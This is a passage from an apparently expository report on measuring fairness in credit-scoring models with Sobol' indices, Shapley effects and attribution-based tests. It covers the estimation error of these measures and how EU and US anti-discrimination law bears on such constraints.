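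The mismatch can be much larger if many applicants have scores close to the cut-off. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women score 90, another 20% of each score 10, and the remaining men score 51 and the remaining women 49. With a cut-off of 50, the bank approves 80% of men and 20% of women. Gender's first-order index for the score is 0.06% and its total index is 0.09%, because nearly all the variation in scores is between the top, middle and bottom groups. Gender's index for the decision is 36%, so in this case it does reveal the problem.

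If the bank raises its cut-off from 50 to 52, it approves 20% of each group and the disparity disappears. An auditor who tested only that cut-off would not know what happens at a slightly lower one. In *Decision-centric fairness*, De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025) address this situation, where the cut-off changes with the budget and is not known in advance. They consider full demographic parity needlessly strict. Instead, they measure the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions above the lowest cut-off the lender might use, and train models to be fair in that region.

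### Errors and biased records

An index of the output also doesn't measure whether the output is right. Suppose the bank approves everyone who has savings. 60% of men and 60% of women have savings, and the same percentage of each would repay a loan. Among men, the savers are exactly the people who would repay. Among women, savings and repayment are unrelated. The decision doesn't use gender and gender doesn't help to predict it, so the first-order index, the total index and the Shapley effect are all zero. Yet the bank approves every man who would repay and no man who would default, while it approves 60% of the women in each group.

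A simulation in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) shows a milder version. The outcome depended on a protected attribute, a proxy for it, and two unrelated inputs. When a neural network was trained on only the two unrelated inputs, its rates of positive predictions for the two groups differed by only 0.015. But two measures of the difference in error rates were 0.095 and 0.119, because the network's inputs contained no information about the part of the outcome that differed between the groups.

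The auditor could calculate an index of the errors instead, but that means trusting the recorded outcomes. If men and women repay equally often, but loan officers have recorded women's late payments as defaults and men's as delays, a model trained on these records will underrate women. The index may show that gender matters to the score, but it can't show whether the cause is the record-keeping or a real difference in repayment. De Vos and colleagues name both as possible sources of unequal scores. Forcing the index to zero makes the average scores equal, but the records are still wrong, and the model still ranks women partly by how likely they are to pay late.

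### When the protected attribute gets no credit at all

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the protected attribute has zero attribution for every person, although the output statistically depends on it. A permitted input X₁ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected attribute is X₁², so half the people belong to group 1 and half to group 4. The model is linear and uses only X₁. In the simplest case, the output is X₁ itself.

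If the auditor ignores correlations between inputs, the protected attribute gets no credit because the model doesn't use it. The attribute also gets no credit when the auditor accounts for correlations. Knowing that a person is in group 4 narrows the output to 2 or −2, but these average zero, as do the possible outputs for group 1. The variance-based indices are zero for the same reason. With a cut-off of 1.5, however, the model approves half of group 4 and nobody in group 1.

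The groups again have equal averages but different spreads, which the Cramér–von Mises index can detect, with a value here of 0.2. The counterexample matters more for attribution reports such as SHAP, since a reader might reasonably take a column of zeros as proof that the attribute is irrelevant. Mougan and colleagues prove that a zero attribution for the protected attribute guarantees full demographic parity if the model is linear and its inputs are all independent of each other, but real inputs hardly ever are.

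### Testing the attributions of every input

They propose looking instead at the attributions of all features except the protected attribute. They say that a model achieves equal treatment if these attributions, taken together, have the same distribution in every group.

1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on the first.
2. Calculate Shapley values for the model's predictions on the second part, and train another classifier, the inspector, to guess each person's group from these values.
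3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the third part. If it is significantly above 0.5, the attributions reveal the group and the model fails.

The test needs no data on true outcomes, so *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) recommends using it to check a model's new predictions before they affect anyone.

A model that passes in the strict sense also satisfies demographic parity, since a person's Shapley values add up to their prediction minus a constant. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one input averages 2 in the first group and −2 in the second, another input does the opposite, and the model adds them. The sum can have the same distribution in both groups, although each input favours a different group.

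Checking the inputs one at a time is not enough either. In another of their examples, two inputs are each 0 or 1, the output is their difference, and the protected group is everyone whose two inputs are equal. An output of 0 identifies the group's members exactly, even though neither attribution on its own gives any information about who belongs to the group.

In simulations, the inspector responded only to inputs that the model used. One input was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with this correlation when the outcome depended on that input, but stayed close to 0.5 when the outcome depended only on other inputs. In the latter case, a classifier given the raw inputs instead of the attributions gave a false positive.

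Mougan and colleagues then tested gradient-boosted trees on four prediction tasks from US census data, comparing pairs of racial groups. They also trained a second inspector on the predictions alone, which in effect tests for demographic parity. The table shows some of the results.

| Prediction | Groups compared | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian, Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
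| Income | Black, Mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian, Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Employment | Other, Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Same address as a year ago | Asian, Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

They treat an AUC below 0.55 as no violation of parity. By that standard, 16 of the 36 comparisons satisfied demographic parity and none satisfied equal treatment. For people assigned to groups at random, the AUC on the income task was 0.501. When the test was repeated with linear models, the results were almost the same whether the Shapley calculation kept or ignored the correlations between inputs.

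A failed test may not show unequal treatment in the ordinary sense. The blind credit score always gives a man and a woman with the same working pattern the same score, but it fails because the attribution of part-time work predicts gender with an AUC of 0.8. Mougan and colleagues illustrate their idea with the anonymous review of scientific papers, where reviewers should judge only the quality of the work. But if papers from one country were better on average, the contribution of quality would differ between countries and an anonymous review would fail the test. A university that adds up marks in mathematics and languages would also fail if men did better in one and women in the other, even if their totals were identical. The test is a stricter version of demographic parity, so anyone who objects to parity has at least as much reason to object to the test.

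Passing isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the inspector. For one model of the income data, the AUC ranged from 0.634 with a single decision tree as the inspector to 0.821 with logistic regression. Logistic regression was the study's standard choice, but it would miss the counterexample with groups 1 and 4. It can only learn that a higher or lower attribution makes one group more likely, and in that example both the highest and the lowest attributions belong to group 4.

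### Comparing process and outcome in the same models

Two models can produce the same distribution of predictions and still apply entirely different criteria to people from different groups. An audit of outcomes would miss this, according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Several researchers therefore treat the fairness of the process as a separate goal, measure it with attributions, and compare it with the fairness of the outcomes.

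*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* takes 100 people, half from each group, and matches each with the most similar person in the other group. It then calculates SHAP values for everyone and tests whether the two sets of values could come from the same distribution. The process score is the p-value of this test, so a score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, and a score of 0.05 or less counts as unfair. The same difference in attributions gives a lower score if the auditor uses more pairs, so the score doesn't measure how large the difference is.

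The study used neural networks trained on nine data sets, with only inputs that were weakly correlated with the protected attribute. Eight of the nine models had process scores of at least 0.94. In seven of the nine, the rates of positive predictions differed by less than 0.1 between groups. The two exceptions both had perfect process scores of 1.000. On Dutch census data, used to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation, the gap between men and women was 0.140, even though each of the nine inputs had a correlation of less than 0.1 with sex. On the COMPAS data, with three inputs, the gap between African-American defendants and others was 0.182.

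A process score based on matched pairs can't capture disparities that arise because the groups have different characteristics. It compares only people who are otherwise alike, such as a man and a woman with the same working pattern.

In a follow-up study, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network for a fair process by adding a penalty for differences between the attributions of matched people. They ran each experiment ten times. For the bank marketing, card default and census income data, they first resampled the records to make them less fair.

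| Data | Process score | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income (sex) | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 |
| Bank marketing (marital status) | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 |
| Card default (sex) | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 |
| Census income (sex) | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 |
| Law students (race) | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 |
| Simulated | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 |

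Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on average. The parity gap shrank on six of the seven data sets, so a fairer process often brings fairer outcomes. On the seventh, COMPAS, the gap grew slightly even though the process score rose almost to 1. In the simulated data, as the researchers strengthened the relation between the outcome and the protected attribute, the parity gap rose from 0.012 to 0.222 while the process score stayed near 1.

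Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they instead trained models with three established methods for reducing the parity gap. The gap shrank considerably, but the process scores fell from fairly high levels on the COMPAS and law student data and stayed near zero elsewhere. SHAP values showed that the new models favoured members of the disadvantaged group because of their group. The bank's gap-removing score likewise gives a woman 1.2 points more than a man with the same working pattern.

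Wang and colleagues conclude that an unfair process affects outcomes more than biased data does. The evidence for this is weak because they produced the unfair processes by deliberately training models to treat matched people differently, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly they trained for that difference.

### Explanation Difference

*Explanation Difference* (Germino, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called EDiff that needs no matched pairs. For each person, one makes a copy that differs only in the protected attribute and calculates the attributions of all inputs for both versions. EDiff is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of attributions, averaged over everyone. Its ideal value is zero.

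For the bank's scores, EDiff again depends on how one calculates attributions. If one ignores the correlation between gender and part-time work, EDiff is 0 for the blind score and 1.2 for the gap-removing score, so limiting EDiff amounts to requiring that the score ignore gender. If one keeps the correlation, EDiff is 1.2 for both scores and, like the Shapley effect, can't distinguish them.

The experiment covered nine data sets, including Adult, COMPAS and the German loans. Germino and colleagues trained a neural network simultaneously for accuracy (measured by F1 score), equal rates of positive predictions, and a low EDiff. They compared it with an ordinary network, five existing fairness methods, and other versions of their own method, over ten random splits of the data. The table gives the average rank of four of the nine models, where 1 is best.

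| Model | F1 | Parity | EDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Established method for fair outcomes (Agarwal and colleagues) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| EDiff only | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| All three goals | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The method for fair outcomes improved parity but did worse on EDiff than the ordinary network. Training for EDiff alone gave good results on both kinds of fairness but the worst predictions of all nine models. Good fairness scores and poor predictions can occur together because a model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by both measures.

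To compare the models overall, Germino and colleagues considered every possible weighting of the three goals and checked which model had the best weighted score. Theirs had the best score for 59% of the weightings, and the next best method did for 17%. The comparison favours their model because none of the competing methods was designed to lower EDiff.

Two models of law students' bar exam results show what EDiff adds. The rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 0.0027 in the first model and 0.0003 in the second. But EDiff was 0.03 for the first and 0.43 for the second, which lowered men's scores because of their gender to offset their advantage on other inputs. The example comes from a single run. Small parity gaps are also easy to get on this data, because about eight students pass for every one who fails, and a model that predicts a pass for nearly everyone will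 have a small gap anyway.

Attribution-based measures can also give conflicting results. The model trained only for EDiff had the best average rank on EDiff but the second worst on the process score from *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*. A company could therefore pass or fail an audit of its process depending on which of the two measures the auditor chose.

### One constraint among several

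Defenders of these measures can reply that nobody has to rely on a single number. Germino and colleagues present EDiff as "one component in a holistic approach", alongside participatory design, governance and human oversight. A specification in Ruess's language can also contain several limits, so a regulator could combine a cap on gender's share of the score with a minimum ratio of approval rates and a limit on differences in error rates. Each limit would rule out some models that the others allow.

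This is a good defence of importance constraints but not of Ruess's stronger claim that Shapley-Owen effects are the only way to measure fairness. In the example of the bank that lends to savers, gender has a Shapley effect of zero, yet women who would repay are much less likely to get a loan than men who would.

Attributing the disparity itself instead of the variance, as Amri-Jouidel and colleagues do for error rates, avoids some of the problems. Adding unrelated variation to the score then can't make a given difference look smaller.

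Adding constraints also involves trade-offs. The model that Germino and colleagues trained for three goals didn't rank first on any of them, and someone has to decide which kind of unfairness to tolerate.

A cap can still be useful, because a high first-order index means that the groups' average scores are far apart relative to the overall spread. A model that exceeds the cap therefore deserves a closer look, though a model below it may deserve one too. Companies can also manipulate attribution reports to make a model look fairer than it is, so an auditor should check approval rates and errors directly.

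## Can the index be estimated well enough to enforce a limit?

In the bank example, gender's share of the score can be calculated exactly from a table with four cells. A lender with dozens of inputs has to estimate the share from a sample of applicants, and a 5% limit is hard to enforce if the estimate can be wrong by several percentage points.

The first-order index is the easiest to estimate, because the auditor only has to compare the groups' average scores, which requires only the scores and each person's group. The total index is zero for an attribute that the model doesn't take as an input, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The Shapley effect is much harder to estimate.

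### The cost of a Shapley effect

A Shapley effect depends on val for every set of inputs. Ten inputs form 1,024 sets, and twenty form more than a million. Going through every order of the inputs takes even longer. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) presents algorithms that reduce the computation for k inputs from k! × k to 2^k, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs.

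In *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, Hirono and Goda (2026) explain a second difficulty. Calculating val for a set requires knowing how the other inputs vary among people who share the same values on that set. An auditor may be able to simulate complete applicants but not, say, incomes for a given age, postcode and savings.

One solution to the first difficulty is to sample the orders at random, as Song, Nelson and Staum propose in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (Broto, Bachoc and Depecker, 2018) describes the algorithm, which works roughly as follows.

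1. Draw a random order of the inputs and release them one at a time.
2. After each release, pick a person at random and keep the inputs not yet released at that person's values. Draw the released inputs three times from their distribution given those values, and calculate the variance of the three scores.
3. Credit the input just released with the change in this variance since the previous step.
4. Average the credits over many orders and divide by the variance of the score.

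A variance calculated from three scores is very noisy but correct on average, so the errors cancel out over many orders. Broto and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of model runs, it is best to use one person per step and as many orders as possible. With ten inputs, 54,000 runs are enough for 2,000 orders.

They also propose an alternative that estimates val for each set and reuses the result for every input. It divides the runs equally among set sizes, so with the same budget each single input gets 200 runs and each of the 252 sets of five inputs gets about eight. This was more accurate in their experiments, but it has to visit every set, which makes it impractical for models with many inputs.

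### Using records instead of a known distribution

Auditors rarely know the exact distribution of the inputs, but they have records. To estimate how much scores vary among people of the same age and income, they can find the three people in the data who are closest in age and income and calculate the variance of their scores. The simplest version of this nearest-neighbour method doesn't require running the model. A second version runs the model on new combinations of the neighbours' values.

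Broto and colleagues tested both versions on a score that was the sum of ten correlated, normally distributed inputs. They report the squared error summed over all ten Shapley effects. Dividing that sum by ten and taking the square root gives the typical error in one input's effect.

| What the auditor has | Summed squared error | Typical error per input |
|---|---|---|
| The exact distribution of the inputs | 0.0059 | 2.4 percentage points |
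| 10,000 records and new model runs | 0.0066 | 2.6 percentage points |
| 10,000 records and their scores | 0.0074 | 2.7 percentage points |

Replacing the exact distribution with records makes little difference. But even the smallest of these errors is about half of a 5% limit. This accuracy may be enough to tell which inputs matter most, but not to decide whether gender's relative importance is 4% or 6%. More model runs would reduce the part of the error that comes from randomly sampling the inputs.

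The method becomes less accurate as the number of inputs grows, because few people are similar on many characteristics at once. Broto and colleagues prove a convergence rate at which halving the error takes about four times as many records when matching people on one input, and about a thousand times as many when matching on five.

Estimating all the Shapley effects of a model that predicts ozone levels took about five minutes on a personal computer, using real data with nine inputs and 1,041 records. One estimate, for whether the day was a holiday, was slightly negative, which must be an estimation error because Shapley effects cannot be negative.

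Hirono and Goda use Markov chains when an auditor can simulate complete applicants but not applicants with some inputs fixed at given values. The chains change the unknown inputs step by step until their distribution is approximately right. Stopping after a limited number of steps leaves a bias, which they remove by running a second chain one step behind the first and adding up the differences between the two until the chains meet. Under suitable conditions, the resulting estimates are right on average and the expected amount of computation is finite.

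### Ruess's polynomial method

Ruess takes a different approach, which separates the calculations that depend on the model from those that don't. It begins by writing the model as a sum of polynomials in the inputs,

f = y₀ + y₁Ψ₁ + y₂Ψ₂ + …,

where each polynomial Ψ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. This is called a polynomial chaos expansion. The variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients y₁², y₂² and so on.

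If the inputs are independent, this variance is easy to divide among them. The squared coefficient of a polynomial goes entirely to its input if it contains only one, and a third goes to each if it contains three. These fractions are the same for every model, so one can calculate them in advance. The four-term split in the Boolean example was an expansion of this kind. The squared coefficients also give the interaction index of any set of inputs.

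In practice, the expansion can include only a finite number of polynomials. Ruess shows that the resulting error is at most a constant times the variance that the omitted polynomials explain. The paper writes this constant as a long sum, but it simplifies to 2^(s−1) for a set of s attributes. If the expansion explains 99% of the variance, the Shapley effect of gender is off by at most 1 percentage point, and the interaction index of gender and ethnicity by at most 2 percentage points.

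Reaching 99% can take a lot of computation. With ten inputs and polynomials up to degree 3, the standard way to calculate the coefficients takes 4¹⁰ model runs, which is over a million. Ruess relies on approximations that need less computation and on the observation that, in engineering, usually only interactions between a few inputs matter.

Yes-or-no decisions are particularly hard to approximate with polynomials, because polynomials are smooth and a decision jumps at the cut-off. Suppose a lender uses one input, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and approves everyone above 0. Polynomials up to degree 1 explain 75% of the variance in this decision, those up to degree 3 explain 86%, and those up to degree 5 explain only 90%. Ruess gives no numerical test of the algorithm.

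### Why the method fails when inputs are correlated

To apply the expansion to correlated inputs, Ruess first converts them into independent ones with the Rosenblatt transform. This transform takes the inputs in some order and replaces the first with its percentile, the second with its percentile among people who have the same value of the first, the third with its percentile among people who share the first two, and so on. According to a key lemma in the paper, this leaves all Shapley-Owen effects unchanged.

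A case with two inputs shows that the lemma is false. Let A be a protected attribute such as age and X a permitted input. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the score is f = X. Iooss and Prieur's formula for an unused input gives A a Shapley effect of 0.6²/2 = 0.18.

If A comes first in the order, the transform splits X into a part that A predicts and an independent remainder E, which also has variance 1:

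f = 0.6A + 0.8E.

The transformed A explains 0.36 of the variance, and the transformed X, which contains only E, explains 0.64. These shares don't overlap, so they are also the Shapley effects. If X comes first instead, the transformed X determines the score completely and the transformed A explains nothing.

| Inputs | Shapley effect of A | Shapley effect of X |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.82 |
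| Transformed, A first | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Transformed, X first | 0 | 1 |

Ruess's proof assumes that any set of transformed inputs explains as much as the same set of original inputs. This holds for sets at the beginning of the order, but not for all sets. For example, when A comes first, the original X explains the whole score, while its transformed version explains only 0.64.

With a 5% limit, the same blind score would pass or fail depending on the order the auditor chose. The lemma holds when all inputs are independent, but then there are no proxies. The error bound doesn't help either, because it only guarantees that the result is close to the Shapley effect of the transformed inputs.

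Ruess mentions that d inputs allow d! different transforms, one for each ordering of the inputs. Bénesse and colleagues place an input first for the indices that include its influence through correlation, and last for those that exclude that influence. The two wrong answers in the table, 0.36 and 0, are the first-order and total indices of A.

Using several orders fixes the method, since val is correct for every set at the beginning of an order. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* reorders the inputs for each group in this way. With ten inputs, 252 well-chosen orders are enough to put every set first at least once. But each order needs its own expansion, so the method loses its main advantage, which was needing only one. The transform also requires continuous inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to gender.

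### How far can chance move the estimate?

Even when the index is calculated perfectly, its value varies from one sample of applicants to another. Bénesse and colleagues prove that, in large samples, estimates of their four Sobol' indices are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard error proportional to 1/√n for n people. An auditor can therefore report a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate for these indices, but the theorem doesn't cover Shapley effects.

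Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, derive valid confidence intervals for a related measure of how much each input helps to predict an outcome. Their method examines a random sample of the sets of inputs rather than all of them, and the number sampled grows in proportion to the number of people in the data.

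*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) does the same for a measure that accounts for correlation between inputs. This measure equals the Shapley effect before division by the variance of the score. In a simulation with 500 people and five independent inputs, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs. The theory assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't cover gender or ethnicity.

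Estimates of importance also tend to be too high when the true value is close to zero, because chance differences between groups count as explained variance. If a score is unrelated to group membership, the estimated first-order index is still (K − 1)/(n − 1) on average, where K is the number of groups and n is the number of applicants. For two genders and 1,000 applicants, this is a negligible 0.1%. But two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands form 40 combinations, which raises the average estimate to 3.9%, most of what a 5% limit would allow.

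In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) find the same problem in measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups. On average, the estimated variance between groups exceeds the true variance by the mean sampling variance of the groups' results. Small groups contribute most to this excess. If the true approval rate is 50%, the sampling variance is 0.0125 for a group of 20 people and 0.00025 for a group of 1,000. In the Adult income data, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one.

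The bootstrap, a common way to obtain an interval, makes this worse because it draws many new samples from the auditor's own records and recalculates the measure each time, which adds a second layer of chance variation. Lum and colleagues therefore correct for both layers. On the Adult data, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences in performance between groups, but these were no longer significant after the correction.

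Weighting all groups equally prevents a small minority from having almost no effect on the index, but it also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a bank approves half of its 1,000 applicants regardless of ethnicity, and 20 of them belong to a minority. The estimated index averages about 1.3% with equal weights, compared with 0.1% when groups are weighted by size, and it exceeds 5% in roughly one audit in twenty.

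### Turning an estimate into a pass or a fail

The simplest rule passes a model if its estimated index is below the limit. With a limit of 5%, a model whose true index is exactly 5% passes about half the time. A stricter rule requires the upper confidence bound to be below 5%, so the lender has to show that the model complies.

For two groups of equal size with normally distributed scores, the first-order index is r², the squared correlation between group and score. Its standard error is about 2r(1 − r²)/√n. The table uses one-sided 95% limits, which lie 1.645 standard errors from the estimate.

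| Applicants | Lower limit if the estimate is 4% | Upper limit if the estimate is 4% | Highest estimate that passes the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2% | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

A bank with 1,000 applicants would therefore have to aim for about 3% to meet a 5% limit. The auditor should also use different data from those the bank used to build the model. If the bank chose the weights to make the index exactly 5% on its own records, recalculating the index on those records will always give 5%.

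A regulator could instead fail a model only if the lower confidence limit is above 5%. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) gives a lower limit for a related measure that remains valid even if the true importance is zero. Such a limit can show that a model exceeds the cap, but not that it complies. Under this rule, a bank with 1,000 applicants would pass with any estimate up to about 7.6%, and a bank with fewer applicants could pass with an even higher one. Lenders would then benefit from keeping fewer records, whereas under the stricter rule they benefit from keeping more.

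Upper limits are unreliable when the estimate is close to zero. If the estimate is exactly zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and so an upper limit of zero, no matter how few people the auditor has examined. But with 100 applicants, an estimated correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.2, which means an index of up to 3.8%. When there are only two groups, the auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the interval for the correlation and then squaring it.

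Shapley effects have the same problem but no such simple solution. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a way to widen the interval, with an upper limit of

estimate + z × standard error + c/√n,

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit and c can be any positive constant. This is valid in large samples, but the choice of c can decide the result. With 1,000 applicants, c = 1 adds 3.2 percentage points and c = 0.1 adds 0.3. A regulator would have to fix c in advance.

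### When ethnicity is a guess

All these calculations assume the auditor knows which group each person belongs to. In the United States, lenders that lack this information often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The auditor can then assign each person to their most likely group or count each person in every group, weighted by the probabilities.

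In the bank example, the estimate can go wrong if the bank has no gender column and infers gender from working pattern. Someone who doesn't work part-time has an 80% probability of being a man, so the auditor either treats this person as a man or counts them as 0.8 of a man and 0.2 of a woman. The table shows the average gap between men and women that each method would find, ignoring the sign.

| Score | True gap | Gap using probabilities | Gap using the most likely gender |
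|---|---|---|---|
| X (blind) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| A (gender itself) | 2.0 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| X − 0.6A (gap-removing) | 0 | 0.77 | 1.28 |

Using probabilities gives the right answer for the blind score, because men and women with the same working pattern get the same score. It underestimates the gap by almost two-thirds for the score based only on gender, and it indicates a large gap for the score that has none. Using the most likely gender gives the wrong answer for all three scores. An auditor with only inferred genders can't tell which case applies, even with a larger sample.

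Errors in the inferred groups bias the measured index downward if they are unrelated to the scores. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of the people in each of two equally large groups. The measured gap between the groups is then 60% of the true gap, and the measured index is 36% (0.6 squared) of the true index. A model with a true index of 10% would therefore have a measured index of 3.6% and pass a 5% limit. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it, but in this example needs almost three times as many people for the same precision.

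*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) compares the bias from inferred groups with sampling error, in simulations based on BISG probabilities. It proposes an upper bound on the bias rather than an exact calculation, and the bound depends on assumed ranges for quantities that the auditor can't observe. Modest ranges were enough for the bound to cover the true bias even in fairly extreme scenarios. An auditor could add such a bound to the upper confidence limit and compare the total with the cap.

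Small groups have both problems. In the study's sample, 0.7% of people were American Indian or Alaska Native. At that rate, 1,000 applicants would include about seven. No method can precisely estimate a group's average score from seven people, and the auditor wouldn't know for certain who the seven are.

A lender with a million customers can estimate the index by asking a random sample for their ethnicity instead of guessing everyone's. If the groups are of similar size, 5,000 answers are enough to distinguish an index of 4% from one of 5%. However, the lender has to be allowed to ask, and people who decline to answer may differ from those who do.

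## Does the law require, allow or forbid such a constraint?

No regulator appears to have set a limit on a Sobol' index, a Shapley effect or any other share of variance. Some existing laws instead forbid companies from using gender or ethnicity in decision models, some forbid differences between groups that a company can't justify, and a few deal with proxies. These laws determine which importance constraints a company may adopt and how it may meet them. Several US rules have changed since 2025.

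### Insurance prices in the European Union

European insurers used to charge men and women different prices. For new contracts, Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113/EC, on equal treatment in goods and services, bans differences in individual premiums and benefits that result from using sex in the calculation. Article 5(2) let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

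A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged the exception. In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, struck it down because it had no time limit. The ruling took effect on 21 December 2012. Since then, insurers have been unable to justify charging men more by proving that men have more accidents.

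Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers may still use gender in calculations for a whole portfolio, as long as this doesn't lead to different prices for individual men and women. They may also use a factor correlated with gender if it affects the risk in its own right. For example, engine size can influence the price of motor insurance, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. This condition is close to the idea behind PD, the measure of proxy discrimination in insurance prices, but the Commission gives no formula or threshold for it.

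The directive also forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Directive 2000/43/EC contains the same test for racial and ethnic origin. A bank whose blind score approves 80% of men and 20% of women would have to justify its use of working hours, for example by showing that they predict repayment and that other information that harms women less would not predict it as well. Neither directive specifies how large the disadvantage must be to count as indirect discrimination.

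### Sensitive data under the AI Act

Measuring the importance of ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity. EU data protection law treats this as a special category of data, which companies may process only in exceptional cases. Gender is not a special category, so the ordinary rules apply. The AI Act already contained an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems.

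The processing must be strictly necessary, as the EU's data protection authorities had recommended according to National Law Review. The company must also meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The company limits re-use of the data, secures it, and controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
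- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties makes it hard to give the records to an outside auditor, so the company may have to calculate the index itself. The company must also delete the data, which is easier if it repairs the model once than if it uses a formula that needs every new applicant's ethnicity, such as the regression on residuals.

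High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those for credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance. Providers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against those biases. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Act does not define bias numerically. Article 4a permits but does not require bias detection for systems that are not high-risk.

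### Employment and credit in the United States

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which is different treatment because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to one group from a neutral practice. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids both. Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991:

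1. The worker shows that a practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue, but it has changed what agencies enforce. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb that agencies use, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission may soon rescind it.

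The change has gone furthest in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, age and several other attributes. From 1977, its implementing rule, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test". Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* quotes the standard, under which a practice with unequal effects had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. For example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but the lender could probably keep it if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

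The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test from the regulation in April 2026. Under the CFPB's new text, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the statute does not cover disparate impact. A neutral criterion is illegal only if it functions as a proxy that somebody designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. Credit scoring systems that meet the regulation's statistical standards may use age as an input, as long as it doesn't count against elderly applicants. No other prohibited basis may be used as a variable.

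The CFPB mainly argues that the statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and has no wording about effects. The Supreme Court relied on wording about effects in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), when it accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Opponents answer that the Senate report on the 1976 version of the credit law left courts free to look at effects and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Some also argue that the statute does contain wording about effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

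The new rule has been in force since 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in May but did not ask for a preliminary injunction. Written arguments in that case will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

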